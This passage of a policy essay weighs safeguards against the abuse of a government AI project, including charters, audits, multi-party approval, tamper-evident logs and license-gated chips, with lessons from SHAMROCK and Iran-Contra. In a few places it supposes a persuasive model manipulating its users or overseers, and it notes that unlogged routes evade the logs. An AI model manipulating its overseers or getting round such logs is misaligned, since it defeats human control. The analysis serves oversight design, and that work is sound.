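Presidents demanded or approved many of the abuses in the record, and they can give orders to a civilian body too. Since the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision in June 2026, Congress can do less to stop presidents from firing the heads of such bodies. Iran-Contra is good evidence for this objection, since the White House had its own staff support the Contras after Congress barred the intelligence agencies from doing so.

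But where the AI is housed affects how much a president can do before other people find out. Suppose he wants a list of everyone who helped organize a labor strike. At the NSA, a few cleared employees could run the search on messages the agency already has. A civilian AI body would first have to get the messages from the NSA. Its lawyers would ask what law allowed that, and many of its staff would be used to working in public. The president might still get his list, but more people would have a chance to refuse or to warn Congress.

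Some abuses came from the agencies themselves. The CIA, for example, kept opening mail after telling President Nixon that it had stopped. Moving advanced AI out of the intelligence agencies would do little to stop a president who is willing to fire everyone who objects, but it could make abuse slower and harder to hide.

### Companies keep secrets too

SHAMROCK depended on private companies that never asked what the NSA was doing with the telegrams. AI companies also have commercial reasons to hide problems. Ackerman recalls that OpenAI's board said it fired Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications".

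One reply is that the telegraph companies had no reason of their own to copy everyone's telegrams and did it because the Army asked. Their independence also helped expose the program, because Bella Abzug's House subcommittee could go to them directly despite Ford's objections. If the government had owned the telegraph lines, Ford would have controlled their records too.

That reply shows only that companies can be useful witnesses. They are unlikely to resist the government for long. Anthropic says that the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, so other companies now know that they could lose business if they refuse the government.

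The SHAMROCK objection is therefore most serious for a private company that works closely with an intelligence agency. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would be such an arrangement, although he expects Congress to fund it and so have a say in it. If investors funded it instead, Congress would lose much of that say, and the company could still withhold information about its work from the public because it was classified.

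## Which safeguards would close the gaps?

If the government ever starts its own AGI project, it will probably do so in a crisis and use whatever plan is already available. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives this as a reason to work out the safeguards in advance. The main proposals are a published charter, published legal opinions, expiry dates, fuller notice to Congress, outside audits, protection for people who report abuse, approval by several parties, and logs kept outside the agency.

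### Rules the public can read

A *charter* is a law that defines what an agency may do. The NSA had none during SHAMROCK. In a charter for an AI project, Congress could forbid particular uses, such as compiling a list of people who attended a protest, and bar spending on those uses. The limits would have to be specific, because a ban on "unlawful" surveillance forbids nothing new. A charter would also be harder to remove than an internal rule. Forethought points out that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time.

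A publication rule would make it harder for the government to reinterpret those limits in secret. Since 2015 the government has had to publish the FISA court's important rulings, but not the opinions that executive branch lawyers write. Congress could extend the requirement to any legal opinion that an agency relies on to run an AI system, with names, targets and techniques removed. It could also provide that an opinion protects nobody from prosecution until the government publishes it, which would give officials their own reason to want it published.

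An *expiry date* ends a power unless both chambers of Congress vote to renew it. To take away a permanent power that the president wants to keep, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but collection continued under a court approval that outlasted the law. An expiry date for an AI system should therefore apply to running the system, not only to the law that authorizes it.

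### People who can look inside

Telling the full intelligence committees about a frontier model would do little good if members could not evaluate it, as Senator Jay Rockefeller could not evaluate Stellar Wind. Since 2004 the Senate has funded an aide for each member of its intelligence committee. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service discussed doing the same in the House and reported that advocates saw no obvious disadvantage except the cost. An aide with technical training and a security clearance could ask for a model's test results instead of a summary.

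The aide would also have to reach the right people. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI report that draws on more than 100 interviews, argues that overseers should talk to a project's researchers "directly and constantly". It says some AI companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. Most of the report's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check this. But it fits the SHAMROCK inquiry, in which Louis Tordella told a Senate investigator more than the NSA's official briefing did.

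Outside auditors would compare an agency's account with its records. The Government Accountability Office, which does audits for Congress, already has legal authority to audit the intelligence agencies. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Director of National Intelligence promised it cooperation in a 2011 directive except on "intelligence capabilities and activities", which covers most of what an auditor would want to see. Congress would have to override that exception. Forethought also wants the office to have more capacity to audit AI in national security work.

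Employees who report abuse need better protection. Forethought proposes making it easier for national security staff to talk to Congress, and Harris and Harris propose requiring a project's staff to report problems. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that one existing law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. This could be hard to prove because experts disagree so much about AI's dangers. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That protection would not help an engineer who reports an illegal search of Americans' messages, so Congress would also have to let her sue over reprisals.

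### Keys and logs

No single person should be able to use the most powerful systems or change their instructions. Harris and Harris take the nuclear chain of command as their model. They say the president does not always decide whether to launch. In some circumstances, base commanders or similar officers have that authority, with further checks, so that they can respond quickly. An AI project would also have to settle which decisions a few people may make immediately and which must go to someone more accountable to voters.

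Use of an AI model is harder to restrict than use of a nuclear weapon, whose operator can choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch. An AI user can type anything, so nobody could approve every request in advance. A workable rule might require several people to sign off on rare and important steps, such as retraining the model, changing its standing instructions or connecting it to a new collection of messages. Harris and Harris leave open how many people should sign and how to check that nobody has coerced them. They would also bar anyone from using a highly persuasive model alone, in case it persuaded them to do something they otherwise wouldn't.

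Several approvals are better than one only if the approvers judge independently. If each of three approvers wrongly accepts an improper request one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it once in 125 times. But if all three rely on the same false briefing, and it fools all of them or none, they will all accept it one time in five. Fourteen FISA court judges approved the telephone program, but they all heard only from the government.

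A *tamper-evident log* makes changes to old records detectable. Each time someone uses the system, software computes a short code, called a hash, from the new entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If a court keeps a copy of the latest hash and the agency then rewrites the log, the court can find the mismatch.

Forethought proposes making such logs federal records and having software send suspicious entries to a body like the FISA court or a congressional committee. But the software can't flag activity that was never logged, and some of the FBI's search filters left no record. So the developers would have to make the logged route the only way to reach the model.

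### A safety plan for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a government AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with the power to stop the project. Staff would have to show the board that the next step was safe at four points: before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

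Two other bodies would watch the daily work. An internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. It could have its own special inspector general, as the reconstruction of Afghanistan did. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep this team apart from the managers because people who also have to weigh the benefits of going ahead may underestimate the danger. She concedes that there are no well-established methods for making such estimates.

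Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model could not manipulate them.

This plan is much better at preventing accidents than abuse. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, but not how the government should use it strategically. A reliable system for tracking protesters might therefore pass every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope. She gives three sentences to an "internal coup", in which people inside the project try to seize power, and says that it might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. That could work against a rogue project director, but if the president were part of the plot, he would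 command the troops who were supposed to intervene.

### Would they have caught the old programs?

In the table, a safeguard "catches" a program if it would probably have stopped or exposed the program much sooner than actually happened. These judgments are rough because they can't be tested.

| Safeguard | SHAMROCK | Iran-Contra | Secret reading of "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter with published limits | Doubtful | No | Only if it banned bulk collection |
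| Published legal opinions | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Expiry date | Perhaps | No | Not while the reading was secret |
| Full committees with technical staff | Perhaps | No | Doubtful |
| Outside auditors | Probably | Perhaps | Probably |
| Protected disclosure | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| Several independent approvals | Perhaps | No | Only if one approver heard the other side |
| Logs held outside | Perhaps, from 1964 | Perhaps | No |

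Most of the safeguards would not have stopped Iran-Contra, because the White House moved the work to people and money outside the rules. Reagan's staff broke a published limit, the Boland amendment, and lied to the committee that asked about it. Reagan overrode two cabinet members who objected to the missile sales. An auditor at the CIA might have noticed the missiles but would not have seen the Enterprise's Swiss accounts. Auditors should therefore be able to follow an agency's AI model and the computers it runs on to a contractor or the White House.

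Different safeguards fail against the secret reading of "relevant", because many of the overseers already knew of it. Disclosure to Congress would have told the intelligence committees what they had already heard in briefings. Section 215's expiry date did not help in 2011, because most voters did not know what Congress was renewing. A log of the NSA's searches could have exposed its improper "alert list" but not the legal theory behind the collection. Publication would have exposed that theory immediately. An early audit of the program's results might also have helped, as the oversight board's review did in 2014.

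SHAMROCK looks easier to catch, mainly because so few people outside the NSA ever examined it. A published law already banned the companies from handing over telegrams, so another ban might have made little difference. An auditor with access to the NSA's files would probably have asked about the daily deliveries from New York. An expiry date might have worked, because the Defense Department was willing to drop its own bill in 1948 to avoid a Senate debate. But the copying continued without the bill, so it might also have continued after its legal authority expired.

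### Leaks, delay, theft and capture

Intelligence officials can fairly object that every additional person who knows a secret might leak it. Harris and Harris agree that only a small group should know the details of a project's major decisions. One reply is that overseers can know a program's purpose without knowing all its methods. For example, a committee can learn that the NSA uses a model to search Americans' messages without learning which foreign networks the agency has broken into.

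A stronger objection is that safeguards cause delay. The Congressional Research Service reports that James Clapper, the former Director of National Intelligence, supported oversight but complained that it sometimes turns into "micromanagement". Forethought concedes that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". But some safeguards cause less delay than others. Logging hardly slows an analyst, and the government can publish a legal opinion while a program runs. Safety reviews could take much longer, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that hers would delay AGI until the science improved. Harris and Harris also see an advantage in oversight, because allies might prefer a credibly accountable American project to a Chinese one that wasn't.

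Safeguards also create more material that could be stolen. A foreign spy could learn from a log of analysts' requests what US intelligence wanted to know. The court could hold only the hashes, which would reveal almost nothing. But if the agency then destroyed the log, the court could tell only that entries were missing, not what they contained. Giving the court a full copy would solve that problem but create a second target. Auditors could avoid taking material away by working inside the agency, but when Senate investigators did this, CIA employees got into their files.

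Overseers may also grow too close to the people they watch, which political scientists call *capture*. Some reformers want a joint intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had unusual power and expertise. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress abolished that committee in 1977 partly because it influenced atomic policy while overseeing the agency responsible for that policy. Term limits on the House intelligence committee are meant to prevent capture, but they also force experienced members to leave. Balancing independence and experience is harder with AI because few people understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies a project would hire. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting overseers from independent research groups instead.

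### When the president gives the order

A president who wants to misuse an AI system can replace many of the people meant to stop him, including a special inspector general and the officials who would hear employees' objections. Requiring three signatures helps little if he can fire all three signers.

The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposed in her 2025 paper has a similar problem, which she could not have foreseen. She wants it to have binding authority, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the *Slaughter* decision of June 2026, that authority would probably make it easier for the president to fire the board's members.

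Safeguards outside the executive branch last longer than those inside it. The president can't fire the committees' staff or a judge who holds a copy of the log. He can refuse to let Congress's auditors in, but Congress would know and could cut off the money. He can't veto an expiry date that is already law. He also can't hide a charter that has been published, and engineers and suppliers can use it to recognize an illegal order.

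He could still ignore all of this, and a law alone can't prevent that. Forethought sees the same danger in any very powerful project. Hardware might help. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a RAND proposal, developed mainly for export controls, for chips that work only with a valid license. Congress could adapt the idea by requiring a court to renew the license, so that the computers would stop when the system's legal authority ran out.

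RAND thinks such chips could take several years to develop. An enemy who stole or blocked the license might shut down a system the country needed in a war. A president who controlled the building could order engineers to replace the chips, though he would need their cooperation and enough time.
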